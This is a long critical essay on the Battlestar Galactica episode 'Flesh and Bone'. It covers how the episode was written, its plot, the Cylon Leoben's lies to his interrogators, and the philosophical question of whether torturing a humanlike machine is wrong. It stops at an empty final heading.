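# Battlestar Galactica's "Flesh and Bone": the interrogation of the Cylon Leoben

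## What happens in "Flesh and Bone", and how was it made?

"Flesh and Bone" is the eighth episode of the first season of *Battlestar Galactica*, the American science-fiction series that Ronald D. Moore developed from a 1978 programme of the same name. Toni Graphia wrote the episode and Brad Turner directed it. It aired in Britain on 6 December 2004 and on the Sci Fi Channel in the United States on 25 February 2005. In the main story, a human fighter pilot questions a captured machine that looks exactly like a man. He falsely claims to have hidden a nuclear warhead somewhere among the last ships of the human race. She has guards beat him, then holds his head under water.

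### The premise

Humans living on twelve planets, the Twelve Colonies, built robots called Cylons as servants. The Cylons rebelled, fought a war against their makers, agreed to a truce and disappeared. Forty years later they came back and destroyed the Colonies with nuclear weapons. The military was about to turn the old warship *Galactica* into a museum. It survived because its computers had never been networked, so the sabotage that crippled the other warships could not reach it. It now protects a convoy of civilian ships, known as the fleet. In this episode, the president's whiteboard shows the total number of people aboard, 47,954.

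Some Cylons now have bodies of flesh and blood and pass for human. The characters call them "skin jobs", a slur. These humanoid Cylons come in twelve models, each with many copies that share a face and a general temperament but lead separate lives. When a copy dies, its mind downloads into a new body with its memories intact. Downloading works only within range of Cylon equipment, so a copy that dies too far away is permanently dead.

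Commander William Adama (Edward James Olmos) runs *Galactica* and what is left of the military. The president is Laura Roslin (Mary McDonnell), who was secretary of education, forty-third in the line of succession, until the attack killed nearly everyone ahead of her. She has cancer and takes an extract called chamalla for it. Lieutenant Kara Thrace (Katee Sackhoff), callsign "Starbuck", is one of Adama's pilots. A few episodes earlier she came home in a captured Cylon fighter, and she is still helping work out how it operates.

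Copies of one humanoid Cylon model, played by Callum Keith Rennie, use the name Leoben Conoy. Commander Adama met one in the 2003 miniseries that began the story, at a munitions depot called Ragnar Anchorage, where the copy was posing as an arms dealer. The radiation around the station, harmless to humans, made him ill, and Adama guessed that he was a Cylon. Leoben admitted it, told Adama about downloading and attacked him. Adama beat him to death and brought the corpse back to *Galactica*, where it remains when a second Leoben appears in "Flesh and Bone".

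### The plot

Barr's online guide to the series, *Battlestar Galactica*, dates the story to 25 days after the attack. The episode opens with a dream, brought on by chamalla, in which Roslin meets Leoben in a forest before some force sucks him away through the air. Her aide Billy wakes her with the news that a civilian ship, the *Gemenon Traveler*, is holding a Cylon prisoner, who turns out to be Leoben. The government has only just told the public that Cylons can look human. According to the synopsis Microsoft publishes with the episode, the policy has worked, because someone recognised Leoben from photographs passed around the fleet.

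Adama wants the prisoner killed at once. Roslin insists on questioning him first, and Adama relents on condition that Starbuck does it. Before Starbuck leaves, Adama warns her that the prisoner will talk, mixing truth with lies until she can't tell them apart.

Starbuck finds Leoben sweating, with his head down on the table. He says he was praying. He believes in one God, while she, like most people from the Colonies, worships several. He plays games with her over names, and as she is leaving, he reveals that he knows who she is. Then he tells her about the warhead, which will go off in just under nine hours. Adama orders a radiation search of every ship and tries to calm her by pointing out that Leoben could have picked up her name anywhere.

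The threat puts her in the ticking-bomb scenario, a hypothetical in which a captive knows where a bomb is and torture is said to be the only way to find it in time. She eats a meal in front of Leoben and lets him have the leftovers. As he finishes them, the guards start to hit him, but he only talks more about God. She sends the guards out, and he snaps his chains and pins her to the wall. He could kill her but doesn't. He is then tortured by having his head held in a bucket of water for longer and longer periods, and between immersions he talks about her childhood and her destiny. Battlestar Wiki's *Flesh and Bone* also describes a scene back on *Galactica* in which Adama views the corpse of the Leoben he killed and nearly beats it with a telephone handset.

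A second vision of Leoben prompts Roslin to go to the *Gemenon Traveler*. Just before she arrives, Leoben gives Starbuck what he calls his gift, a prediction that the humans will find Kobol, the birthplace of their race, and that Kobol will lead them to Earth.

Roslin stops the torture. She is angry with Starbuck, though mostly because the methods have not turned up a bomb, as The Federalist's *Revisiting Battlestar Galactica* (2018) observes. She has Leoben cleaned and dried, speaks to him civilly and offers him a truce. He admits that he invented the warhead to buy time, because he was afraid to die. Then he grabs her and whispers that Adama is a Cylon. Roslin immediately breaks the truce and orders the guards to put him out of an airlock into space, a form of execution that viewers and characters call airlocking. Starbuck objects. Leoben leaves the airlock much as he left Roslin's dream,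 and Starbuck presses her hand against the glass as he goes, a shot that Den of Geek's *Battlestar Galactica season 1 episode 8 review* picks out.

Once she has returned to *Galactica*, Starbuck says a prayer asking her gods to look after Leoben's soul, in case he had one. Roslin sits down with Adama, unable to forget what Leoben whispered to her.

The episode has two other storylines. Sharon "Boomer" Valerii (Grace Park), a *Galactica* pilot who has begun to suspect that she is a Cylon, asks the scientist Gaius Baltar (James Callis) to test her blood. He finds that she is a Cylon but is too frightened to tell her. On the ruined planet Caprica, another copy of Boomer's model has orders to keep the stranded officer Karl "Helo" Agathon (Tahmoh Penikett) at a house the Cylons have prepared, or else kill him. She disobeys and runs away with him.

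### From a death-penalty story to an interrogation

Most of what the writers and actors have said about making the episode comes from David Bassom's *Battlestar Galactica: The Official Companion*, the licensed guide to the series, which Battlestar Wiki quotes at length. Graphia explains there that she originally pitched an episode about the death penalty, not torture. In her pitch, a man commits a murder on one of the fleet's ships. The writers then asked why the criminal shouldn't be a Cylon, since the Cylons had murdered, as she puts it, "our entire civilization", and the rest of the episode developed from that idea.

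The change altered the story's subject as well as the scale of the crime. A story about a human murderer would have needed some kind of trial, or at least an argument over whether to hold one. The writers could leave that out once the prisoner was a Cylon. Moore said as much in a 2008 interview that he and his fellow executive producer David Eick gave to three law professors, Solove, Desai and Hoffman, for the blog Concurring Opinions. He said the writers took it for granted that Starbuck could do whatever she liked in that room, and that they were much more interested in how feeling passes back and forth between an interrogator and a prisoner than in the law. Graphia's first idea survives in the last act, when the president puts a prisoner to death on her own authority, minutes after promising him a truce, and nobody suggests a hearing. The episode leaves unclear whether the Colonies had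 ever executed people by airlock before the attack or Roslin thinks of it herself.

Leoben was an easy choice. Bradley Thompson, another of the writers, recalls in Bassom's book that Moore thought of Leoben as "the guy you want to punch the most". Thompson thought Starbuck was the right opponent because she would not let complexities and "smoke and mirrors" confuse her. In the script, she is sent for much the same reason, but Leoben unsettles her within minutes.

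Leoben is also more ambiguous in the finished episode than in the script. Barr notes that the producers shot material, later cut for time, showing that the fleet's security men had found a Cylon device in his possession, identical to one already discovered in *Galactica*'s command centre. A snippet of it appeared later in the season, in "Kobol's Last Gleaming". Starbuck would have had physical evidence of sabotage when she began the interrogation if the scene had stayed in, but in the broadcast version she has only his word for it.

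### The drafts and the network

Moore tells Bassom that the episode was "obviously influenced by the Abu Ghraib incident". American soldiers had abused detainees at that prison in Iraq, and the abuse became public in the spring of 2004, some months before the British broadcast. Early versions of the script were rougher than the finished episode, and in one of them Leoben had electrodes attached to him. Graphia says that Moore took them out because he wanted no "fancy torture techniques" in a series that shows so little high technology, and the bucket of water fits that rule. She adds that the method never mattered much to her, and that the episode was about one of the series' toughest characters coming to feel some empathy for an enemy.

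Eick remembers the same period as more heated. In the interview with Solove and colleagues, he said "Flesh and Bone" caused the worst disagreement the producers ever had with the Sci Fi Channel. He said the channel had mostly been supportive, even brave, and he did not want to tell the usual story of producers saving their show from the executives. But the channel objected to several drafts, which he said were "pretty extreme" in what Starbuck did to Leoben and drew on events at Guantanamo, the American detention camp in Cuba, more literally than the series usually drew on the news.

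The producers replied with the premise of their own story, "it's not a person". If Leoben is only a machine, as Starbuck keeps telling herself, then nobody is being hurt and an executive has nothing to complain about. Eick illustrated the exchange with a scene in which Starbuck gouges out Leoben's eyes, then immediately said that no such scene had ever existed. The reply was a rather good debating move. An executive who asked for less violence against a machine had already reacted to it as if it were a person, and the producers wanted viewers to have, in Eick's words, "the same trouble with it that the network was having".

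It is unclear how much the channel changed. Graphia gives a stylistic reason for cutting the electrodes and does not mention the channel. Eick mentions the channel but doesn't name an actual scene that was cut. He was also speaking more than three years after the British broadcast, about a dispute he had been part of, and the executives were not there to give their side. Both agree that the drafts went further than the filmed episode. Moore and the channel probably both wanted the interrogation toned down, Moore as a matter of taste and the channel because it was nervous, but that is a guess.

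Leoben dies quietly in space. Battlestar Wiki contrasts his death with films such as *Outland*, in which people exposed to a vacuum explode. A quiet death is closer to what would happen to a human body. The wiki leaves open whether broadcasting standards or respect for physiology explains the difference, and both may have played a part.

Thompson attributes Baltar's false result for Boomer to self-preservation. Baltar does not know whether Cylons can share information, so exposing one might make him a target, and he prefers to wait until he can deal with the matter safely. The writers were careless about how long the test takes. It takes a couple of minutes in this episode, but in the next Baltar announces that each test will need eleven hours.

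### The actors

Mary McDonnell told Bassom that she was shocked when she first read the execution and "baulked at it a bit". Roslin, a schoolteacher before she went into politics, gives her word to a prisoner and almost immediately has him killed. By the time McDonnell played the scene, she had worked out how Roslin reached that decision, and she says she felt no ambivalence about it. She had decided that nobody could lead the survivors without sometimes being ruthless. An actor has to find reasons for what the script makes her character do, so McDonnell's account does not settle whether Roslin was right.

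Sackhoff loved making the episode, despite its grim material, and calls Rennie one of the most talented actors she has met. McDonnell enjoyed filming the dream in the forest. She normally worked on the set of the presidential spacecraft, her "little plane", and being out among the trees in a white nightgown made her feel like a child let out into the school yard for the first time in weeks.

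## How does Leoben deceive his captors, and what does he say that is true?

Adama warned Starbuck to expect what Battlestar Wiki calls half-truths from Leoben. Those are harder to guard against than plain lies, because she could ignore a prisoner who lied about everything. Leoben freely admits to being a Cylon and knows who she is, so he has already been right about something by the time he mentions a nuclear warhead. The warhead is the one claim she can't safely dismiss, because thousands of people could die if she wrongly disbelieved it.

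Seven of his statements matter to the story.

| What Leoben tells them | Effect on the listener | What the series later shows |
|---|---|---|
| He knows who Starbuck is | She stops on her way out of the room | True; he had been listening to her on the radio |
| A warhead will go off in under nine hours | Adama searches the fleet; Starbuck turns to torture | False, as he admits to Roslin |
| There is one God, and Leoben has a soul | Starbuck scoffs, then begins to wonder | Never settled |
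| Starbuck had a painful childhood | It unsettles her | True |
| The humans will find Kobol, and Kobol will lead to Earth | He offers it to Starbuck as a gift | True, but the Earth they reach is a ruin |
| Starbuck's role is to deliver his soul to God | She objects to his execution and prays for him | Open to several readings |
| Adama is a Cylon | Roslin has Leoben killed, then investigates Adama | False |

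Leoben lies to Starbuck about the warhead, which he knows doesn't exist. What he says about her childhood is accurate, and he uses it to manipulate her. He seems to believe what he tells her about God, the soul and destiny, though he could be wrong.

Epsicokhan (2005), in *Jammer's Review*, noticed an underlying sincerity in Rennie's performance, as if Leoben believed every word he said to Starbuck. An actor could play a good liar the same way, so the plot is better evidence of Leoben's sincerity. When the guards beat him, he keeps talking about God, which gains him nothing, although he could have stopped the beating for a while by inventing a place for them to search. In *The Plan*, a 2009 film that retells the early seasons from the Cylons' side, he also tells Cavil, a Cylon of another model, that Starbuck has a great destiny, with no human present to deceive.

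### Why he invents the warhead

The threat gives Leoben nearly nine hours in which nobody can sensibly kill him. Roslin kept him alive to learn about the Cylons in general, but Starbuck now mainly asks him about the location of a warhead that doesn't exist. Epsicokhan calls the claim clever because it narrows the interrogation to one thing. Starbuck doesn't learn how many other Cylons are hiding in the fleet.

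His own explanation, fear of death, is plausible. Starbuck is convinced that he is too far from other Cylons to download, and she may well be right. Barr asks whether this copy ever woke in a new body and passed on the fleet's position, and notes that the Cylons never seem to have received it. This doesn't prove that he failed to download because, as Barr adds, an ordinary passenger might not have known the position. Barr also quotes a line from late in the episode that counts against his explanation: "he's not afraid to die".

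In *Tortured logic*, an essay comparing the series with the thriller *24*, Pinedo (2010) says Leoben lied to prolong his life and to spend time with Starbuck, to whom he has a mysterious attachment. Epsicokhan suspected all along that the bomb was a ploy to buy time for philosophising. The two accounts are compatible, but the timing favours Pinedo's. Leoben brings up the warhead after Starbuck has lost patience with him and tried to leave, and the threat gives her a reason to stay.

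Leoben announces the warhead before anyone hits him, which means the blog Galactica FTL (2009) is wrong to treat it as an example of a torture victim saying anything to make the pain stop. TV Tropes seems too generous in describing him as in control throughout and revealing only what serves his mission. He is sweating before Starbuck sits down and is dead within hours, and although he improvises well, the episode never shows that he has a plan.

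### How he could have known so much

Adama guesses that Leoben could have picked up Starbuck's name anywhere, and *The Plan* shows that he is about right. While hiding in the fleet, Leoben hacks into the military's communications and listens again and again to Starbuck training pilots from her Viper, a small fighter. Then he learns that she flew a captured Cylon craft on her own, and he tells Cavil that she "plucked the knowledge from the stream". By the stream he means the course of events, and he tells Starbuck that its current never takes him downstream. So when he stops her at the door by knowing her name, he is mostly recognising someone he has been listening to for weeks. Barr notes that he seems pleased to learn who has come to question him.

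Barr also mentions another story, "Line of Communication", in which Leoben first takes an interest in Starbuck when he sees her among Byron Dane's security staff. Barr thinks the two versions can just about be reconciled. In both, Leoben knows of her by ordinary means.

Leoben's knowledge of Starbuck's childhood is harder to explain, because a pilot training recruits over the radio is unlikely to discuss her mother. TV Tropes calls it an accurate guess, which is possible. Starbuck is brash and quick to sneer, and a shrewd observer might infer a good deal from hours of her reactions. Viewers get a clue when Adama warns her not to let Leoben into her head, and she jokes that her mother always said there was nothing in there. But Leoben isn't present to hear it. Epsicokhan thought the details too personal for a background check and couldn't decide whether Leoben was unusually insightful or a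 skilled manipulator.

Leoben is right about Starbuck's mother, however he knows it. In the third-season episode "Maelstrom", Starbuck tells her husband that her mother repeatedly slammed her hand in a door to punish her for a prank with plastic insects.

*The Plan* adds a supernatural explanation to the ordinary one for how Leoben knows about Starbuck's childhood. When he breaks his chains and takes her by the throat, he has a vision of several of their future meetings. According to Battlestar Wiki, one of these is with the figure in "Maelstrom" who only looks like Leoben. That figure leads Starbuck back to her dying mother's bedside and remarks that he never claimed to be Leoben. If the vision included that bedside, Leoben had seen her mother before he mentioned her, because he talks about Starbuck's childhood later, during the water torture.

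That explanation may be too neat. The film came out almost five years after the episode, and its makers knew how the series ended, so it is poor evidence of what the writers had in mind in 2004. Galactica FTL, written before the film's release, says that the series doesn't explain the source of his knowledge. Still, at least one instance of apparent foresight in "Flesh and Bone" doesn't depend on Leoben, because Roslin dreams of his death before she knows that he is in the fleet. If a human on medication can foresee events, viewers have no reason to assume that a Cylon can't.

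### What becomes of the prophecies

Four episodes later, in "Kobol's Last Gleaming", the fleet finds Kobol. Battlestar Wiki raises the question of whether Leoben meant that Starbuck herself would find it or that humans in general would. Starbuck does play a part, though she does not discover the planet. Roslin believes, from scripture, that the fleet can find the way to Earth from Kobol if someone fetches an artefact, the Arrow of Apollo, from Caprica. She persuades Starbuck to go in the captured Cylon fighter, against Adama's orders.

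Roslin persuades Starbuck to retrieve the Arrow of Apollo by revealing that Adama lied when he told the survivors in the miniseries that he knew where Earth was. He didn't know, and he doubted that it existed. Leoben had given Starbuck better information than her commander when he told her that Kobol would lead the fleet to Earth. In the second season, the arrow opens a tomb on Kobol, where the survivors see the constellations as they appear from Earth.

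When the fleet and its Cylon allies reach Earth, they find "a devastated world", according to the University of Auckland's *Sometimes a Great Notion* (2022), a library record of the fourth-season episode of that name. What Leoben told Starbuck was accurate but left this out. In the finale, she finally leads the survivors to a living planet, which they also call Earth, by entering the coordinates that bring *Galactica* there rather than by following a route through Kobol.

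Leoben's model also helps the prophecy along. In "The Road Less Traveled", Starbuck is 58 days into a search for Earth when a Leoben finds her ship. He urges her to seek answers from the Hybrid, a being aboard a Cylon vessel, and proposes an alliance between his faction and the humans. His help slightly weakens the case for foresight, because the prophecy may have come true through his model's efforts to fulfil it. That doesn't explain the prediction about Kobol, since the interrogated Leoben was dead by the time the fleet got there and no other copy led it there.

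His remark about changing places is a weaker test, because he is talking about the past and says "maybe". In his last speech to Starbuck he suggests that they play different roles each time, and that perhaps last time he was the interrogator and she was the prisoner. Their roles do reverse by the third season, when the Cylons rule New Caprica, a planet where the humans have settled. In Microsoft's *Occupation/Precipice*, a synopsis of the opening episodes, Leoben holds Starbuck captive there. She kills him repeatedly, and each time he returns in a new body. If the copy in the airlock died for good, her jailer is a different Leoben, and she has changed places with another copy of the same model rather than with the prisoner she interrogated.

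The remaining question is how Starbuck delivers Leoben's soul. Battlestar Wiki argues that this can't refer to anything she does in this episode, since Roslin orders the execution over her objection. The wiki points instead to her part in the fourth-season alliance that destroys the Resurrection Hub, a centre of the Cylons' downloading system, or to a later prophecy that calls her the harbinger of death. Both readings assume that delivering a soul means killing someone. A simpler reading is that Starbuck delivers his soul by praying for him in the episode's last minutes. Leoben had asked her to deliver it for his sake, and a prayer is a reasonable way to do that. However, she prays to her own gods, and he wanted his soul to go to his God.

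### The whisper

Leoben tells his last lie right after admitting that he lied about the warhead, when his confession makes him easier to believe. He also suits each lie to its listener. Galactica FTL points out that lying takes a sophisticated grasp of other minds, because the liar has to know what he thinks, what the other person thinks, and which untruth that person will believe. Leoben gives Starbuck, a soldier, a bomb to find, and he gives Roslin, a politician who depends on the military for her survival, a reason to distrust its commander.

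Leoben's claim that Adama is a Cylon is almost certainly a lie. He could in theory have made an honest mistake, because later seasons establish that his model does not know the identities of five of the other humanoid Cylons. Battlestar Wiki also raises the question of which Adama he means, since the commander's son Lee is a pilot on the same ship, but neither man is a Cylon.

The claim is so effective because Adama can't usefully deny it. Boomer shows that a Cylon may not know what she is. Roslin then kills the only person she could have questioned about it. Den of Geek's reviewer, who had spent much of the season guessing who was a Cylon and hadn't yet seen the rest, didn't believe Leoben but expected the "grenade" to affect Roslin's thinking.

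Leoben's whispered claim that Adama is a Cylon makes Roslin suspicious of him in the next episode, "Tigh Me Up, Tigh Me Down", which The Federalist recounts. Roslin proposes Adama as the first official subject of Baltar's new Cylon test, giving the plausible reason that this will build trust in the test and in the leadership. She also sends Billy on a date to pump one of Adama's crew for gossip. Billy learns that Adama has been making unlogged, encrypted calls to another ship, and tells her that there could be legitimate security reasons for them. Adama then goes missing from *Galactica* and returns with Ellen, the wife of his second in command, Saul Tigh. Adama tells Baltar to stop testing him and test Ellen instead. Roslin hears of this without knowing who Ellen is and orders Baltar to switch back. Adama's secrecy is innocent, but it looks like guilt to someone who has heard Leoben's claim.

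Leoben's lie does limited damage. Adama has Roslin arrested at the end of the season over the mission to fetch the arrow, and Moore traces that clash to a strain that had been growing since the two agreed to share power. Leoben told the truth about Kobol, which divides them far more seriously than his lie did, though nothing suggests that he planned this.

### What the humans say to him, and to each other

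Before Leoben whispers to her, Roslin makes what Epsicokhan describes as a promise to spare his life if he tells her where the warhead is. On those terms, he keeps his side of the bargain, since "nowhere" is the correct answer. Roslin might reply that Leoben can't insist on fair dealing when he has just confessed to a hoax.

Galactica FTL is sure that Roslin had decided on the airlock beforehand, though it finds the timing suspicious. It doesn't consider the broken promise much of a moral failing, because Leoben took part in the murder of billions. That may be a reason to think he deserved to die, but it has no bearing on whether she deceived him. If the blog is right, she never meant to keep her promise and lied to get the truth from him. If the whisper changed her mind, she made an honest offer and went back on it within minutes. She gives the order so soon after the whisper that it could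 be a shocked response or something she had already planned.

Baltar's lie to Boomer is more straightforward. When he is reluctant to test her, she reminds him that she and Helo rescued him from Caprica. Six, a Cylon woman whom only Baltar can see, warns him that Boomer's programming will probably make her kill him if he reveals that she is a Cylon, so he tells her she is entirely human. Fear explains this lie better than it explains why he tells nobody afterwards. Galactica FTL takes his silence as a sign that he is loyal to the Cylons, but Thompson's account, that he is waiting for a safe moment to deal with Boomer, fits his later behaviour better.

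So Baltar has already falsified the test's first result when Roslin turns to it to find out whether Leoben told her the truth. Baltar clears Ellen too, and won't answer when Six asks whether he lied about that. Ellen later proves to be a Cylon. In "Kobol's Last Gleaming", Boomer is afraid of hurting someone, and Baltar encourages her to kill herself. She shoots herself but survives and returns to duty. She then flies a mission for Adama and, on her return, shoots him twice in the torso.

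## Is it wrong to torture a machine that bleeds and prays?

Leoben's story about a nonexistent warhead gains him nearly nine hours, and Starbuck spends eight of them torturing him, according to Roslin. She first eats a meal in front of him, and then the beating begins. He bleeds and talks about God during the interrogation. According to Battlestar Wiki, Starbuck reasons that Leoben's programming makes him act human in every respect, so he will have to react as a human would, and enough pain will force him to talk.

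Next she tortures him with water. The wiki suggests that she gets the idea from Leoben, who keeps comparing things to water. "Now the gloves come off," she tells him. Ip (2009), in *Two Narratives of Torture*, links the line to Cofer Black, a former head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, who used the same phrase when he told Congress what had changed after the attacks of September 2001.

Writers on the episode disagree about what to call the water torture. Moore told Solove and colleagues that the audience has to watch Leoben be, "in essence, water boarded", and The Federalist connects the scene with the waterboarding of senior al-Qaeda operatives. Ip uses the word for what the CIA did to its prisoners but not for what Starbuck does to Leoben. He is strictly right, since in waterboarding the interrogator straps the captive down and pours water over a cloth on his face, whereas Leoben's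 head goes into a bucket. The difference matters little morally, because both methods work by making someone feel that he is drowning. Starbuck doesn't dispute the word when Roslin walks in and calls the treatment torture.

### Starbuck's argument

What she says is: "It's a machine, sir, there's no limit to the tactics I can use." Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Leoben is a machine.
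2. Machines have no moral claims, so nothing anyone does to a machine can wrong it.
3. If nothing can wrong Leoben, Starbuck may do whatever she likes to him.
4. So there is no limit to the tactics she can use.

Starbuck leaves out the bomb, which is odd because it is the more respectable excuse. Someone who thinks saving thousands of lives can justify torture would think so even if the prisoner were human, and would accept that the torture should go no further than finding the bomb requires. Starbuck's argument that Leoben is a machine sets no such limit. If it were sound, she could torture him even when no lives were at stake.

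The word "machine" is ambiguous here. It could mean something manufactured. Leoben is a machine in that sense, but how he was made doesn't tell us whether he can suffer. It could also mean a thing with no inner life, like a toaster (another of the humans' names for Cylons). It is quite plausible that nobody can wrong a toaster, but to rely on that, Starbuck would have to show that Leoben is that sort of thing, and she never tries. In his 2008 essay *All Of This Has Happened Before And Will Happen Again*, on City of Tongues, James Bradley describes her as unwilling even to consider that Leoben's suffering might be more than simulated.

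Real law leaves a similar gap. The UN Convention against Torture, as Ip sets it out, allows no exception for war or public emergency, but it defines torture as severe pain inflicted on "a person". A lawyer for Starbuck would argue that Leoben isn't one. That argument has a troubling precedent in the ancient Greeks and Romans, who, Ip points out, reserved torture for outsiders: slaves, barbarians and foreigners. This history doesn't prove that Leoben is a person, but it gives some reason to distrust an interrogator who decides that her prisoner isn't one just when she wants to hurt him.

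### Does the pain have to be real?

Starbuck's method conflicts with her excuse for it. She expects pain to work on Leoben because he responds as humans do, but says she may inflict it because he isn't like humans in the way that matters. She taunts him that he could switch the pain off, but that would make him a machine, and if he wants to be a person he will have to suffer and talk like one. In saying this, she concedes that a Leoben who can't switch off his pain is, by her own test, a person.

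Starbuck's best reply is that Leoben's pain isn't real. In the interview with Solove and colleagues, Moore imagines an interrogator telling herself that the prisoner is only "a really good software program" and that "it's designed to fool me into believing it's human". On this view, the screams are meant to manipulate her, and her sympathy is a weakness that the enemy has learned to exploit. There is some reason to believe this about a Cylon, since Leoben's model passes for human to deceive people, and Leoben has been trying to manipulate her feelings since she sat down.

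But if Leoben only acts out pain, torturing him makes no sense. He can scream for hours and keep his secret, because nothing is pushing him to give it up. When pain gets people to talk, it's because they want it to stop. Starbuck's interrogation can work only if Leoben's pain is bad enough that he wants it to stop, but her excuse is that it isn't bad for him at all.

She might say that his programming copies everything pain does in a human, including the breaking point, but leaves out the feeling. Philosophers disagree about whether that is possible. Functionalists define a mental state by the job it does, so they hold that any state that does the whole job of pain is pain. John Searle objected that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But Searle also thought that minds come from the biology of brains, and Leoben has that biology. Bradley notes that humanoid Cylons are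 almost indistinguishable from humans even at the cellular level. They do differ in some ways, and in a later episode one pushes a computer cable into her arm to communicate with *Galactica*'s systems. Still, someone who doubts that software can feel pain needn't have the same doubt about a body with nerves.

### What the prisoner's body shows

Leoben is sweating before anyone hurts him. Starbuck sees this from outside the room, when he has less reason to perform. He is also hungry enough to eat her leftovers. Neither fact proves much alone, since a car needs fuel without feeling hungry, but together with the blood they show that his body reacts to need and injury much as hers does.

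His fear of dying is better evidence, though it rests partly on his word. Bradley says that Leoben doesn't fear death, but Leoben tells Roslin that he does, and he has just lied about a nuclear warhead to delay it. Starbuck's plan assumes that he can be frightened. Amy Kind, in a chapter of Eberl's *Battlestar Galactica and Philosophy* (2008), observes that a Cylon who expects to download doesn't worry about whether the one who wakes up will be himself. One Cylon in the third season repeatedly kills herself, confident that she will come back. Drowning would be a poor threat against a prisoner like that. It is a serious threat to Leoben only if he is too far from other Cylons to download, as Starbuck is convinced he is, and would die permanently, as she would.

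On the other hand, Leoben's strength and composure may mean that pain troubles him less than it would a human. He snaps his chains as soon as the guards have left, so he could presumably have snapped them while they were hitting him. Epsicokhan, posting on Yahoo Groups, wrote of his "utter Cylon implacability". But neither trait shows that he feels no pain. A gorilla is stronger than a man and can still be hurt, and human prisoners have also kept talking about God under torture.

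Later episodes make the simulation theory harder to hold. Cavil, another Cylon, complains that his third download felt like a white-hot poker through the skull. In "Downloaded", a second-season episode set mostly among Cylons, Boomer wakes in a new body and sinks into rage and despair, and another Cylon can't stop thinking about her part in killing billions of people. If Cylons only simulated feelings to fool humans, they would have little reason to do it among themselves. Starbuck can't know any of this when she interrogates Leoben. But claiming "no limit" requires near certainty that he feels nothing, and what she can see for herself already suggests otherwise.

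### Is Leoben a person?

Robert Arp and Tracie Mahaffey take up the question in another chapter of the book that Eberl edited. They separate "person" from "human". A person, on their account, is a bearer of rights and responsibilities, and societies have at various times refused that status to women, children and slaves, all of them human. They ask five things of a person:

- the ability to reason
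- mental states such as beliefs, desires, emotions and self-awareness
- language that does more than transmit information
- relationships with other persons
- moral responsibility, as a free being who could have done otherwise

On language, they say that a bee's dance tells other bees where the pollen is but, as far as anyone knows, doesn't express joy or regret.

They find that Cylons qualify on every count. Most of their examples come from later seasons, in which Cylons fall in love, marry, raise children, regret the genocide and argue about policy. Leoben's own behavior is also fairly good evidence. He invents a lie that suits his circumstances, talks at length about what he is, and forms some sort of relationship with Starbuck, though she didn't seek one.

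I'd press harder on two of the five tests.

Arp and Mahaffey judge mental states by what Cylons say and how their faces look, the same evidence that Moore's suspicious interrogator refuses to trust. They also set aside whether one of their main examples has free will, although their definition of a person requires it. So the chapter won't persuade anyone who already thinks Cylons are puppets, but that person must then say what a Cylon would have to do to count as a person.

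Personhood wouldn't only help Leoben, because Arp and Mahaffey conclude that Cylons, as persons, must answer for murdering billions, and that humans must stop them. If Leoben took part, he should be put on trial, whereas Starbuck treats him as an object. Her argument also fails if he isn't a person. A dog has no language in Arp and Mahaffey's sense and isn't responsible for its actions, but it is still wrong to hold its head under water. If Leoben can suffer, that alone limits what she may do to him.

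### What the torture does to Starbuck

Even if Leoben feels nothing, a second objection is that torturing him is bad for Starbuck. Immanuel Kant thought this way about animals. In his view, a man who shoots his faithful old dog does the dog no wrong, but he hardens himself towards people. By the same reasoning, even if nothing can wrong Leoben, it doesn't follow that Starbuck may do whatever she likes to him. Bradley goes further and says that by refusing to concede Leoben's humanity, Starbuck becomes what she wants to destroy.

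Starbuck's behaviour afterwards doesn't quite fit the idea that torturing Leoben simply hardened her. She pleads for his life, presses her hand to the glass as he dies, and prays for him. Moore's account is closer to what happens on screen. He says that however often she tells herself Leoben is a thing, she can't help making a human connection with him. In the interview by Solove, Hoffman and Desai, law professor Deven Desai called the prayer a great moment and said that direct contact makes it harder to keep seeing someone as alien. The harm to Starbuck may be that she comes to believe she has tortured somebody and can no longer make it up to him.

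Adama is the better example of Kant's argument. He nearly beats a corpse with a telephone handset. The corpse can't feel the blow or tell him anything, so if striking it is wrong, it is wrong because of what Adama does to himself. His anger is also hard to reconcile with his instruction to Starbuck to remember that the prisoner was a machine, because he hates this dead Cylon as though it had been a man.

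Kant's objection is that torturing Leoben would damage Starbuck's character, and the other objection is that it would harm Leoben. A drug that let her torture him without any effect on her character would remove only the first objection. If Leoben can suffer, what happens to him is the main reason to stop, and her conscience is a way of noticing it.

### The airlock

After Roslin halts the torture, she first refers to the prisoner as "this man, this machine, whatever it is". She apologises to him as if he were a person, though the apology may be a tactic. A few minutes later she is sure he is a machine. She tells Starbuck that Leoben has endangered the fleet and that they should get rid of a deadly machine. Starbuck, who had defended herself by saying that he was a machine, now argues for his life.

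Roslin has a serious case that Leoben is too dangerous to keep. He has set the whole fleet searching for a bomb, lied to everyone who questioned him, and shown that ordinary chains won't hold him. She is responsible for fewer than 48,000 people, and a mistake could kill them all. He can also do harm by talking, as he has just done to her. She can reach this conclusion without thinking him a mere machine, since people have said the same of human enemies.

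Her case is weaker if it rests on what other Cylons did. Kind treats copies of one model as different individuals, and her example is Athena, the copy of Boomer's model who ran away with Helo. Lee Adama puts a gun to Athena's head when he first sees her, because Boomer shot his father. Athena later tells him, correctly, that it wasn't her. By the same reasoning, the prisoner isn't responsible for another Leoben's attack on Adama at Ragnar, only for his own part in the war, which nobody establishes before he dies.

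Downloading makes the execution harder to defend as a light penalty, because killing Leoben protects the fleet only if it destroys him for good. If he is within range, he loses his body and suffers a headache, but the Cylons receive everything he has learned about the fleet. If he is out of range, they receive nothing, and he does not come back. Kind, drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit, allows that Boomer would partly survive her own death through Athena, who has many of her memories. Leoben could survive in that way only if another copy had received his memories.

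Roslin could have kept Leoben in a stronger cell and ordered the guards not to talk to him. That would have been risky, and he was a far less promising prisoner than Athena, who helps the humans. But *Galactica*'s crew does later hold Athena in a cell built for her, and the ship survives. Since Leoben was already in custody and there was no bomb, Roslin had time to find out whether a cell would be enough.

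Athena's cell is also where Adama changes his mind about Cylons. Moore told Solove and colleagues that during a year the series mostly skips, Adama would sit there talking with her and listening, and at some point he stopped thinking of her as a machine. Moore thinks Adama would probably call her an exception, because extending the idea to all Cylons would challenge the righteousness of the human cause. Roslin holds out longer. Moore says that to consider wiping out the Cylons in the third season, she has to believe they are just machines. He asks, "The Cylons say they have souls. Can we say they don't?" Den of Geek's *New Battlestar Galactica interview sheds light on Cylon rights* treats "Flesh and Bone" as a reference point for the humans' change of view.

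## Does the episode condemn torture, and how was it received?

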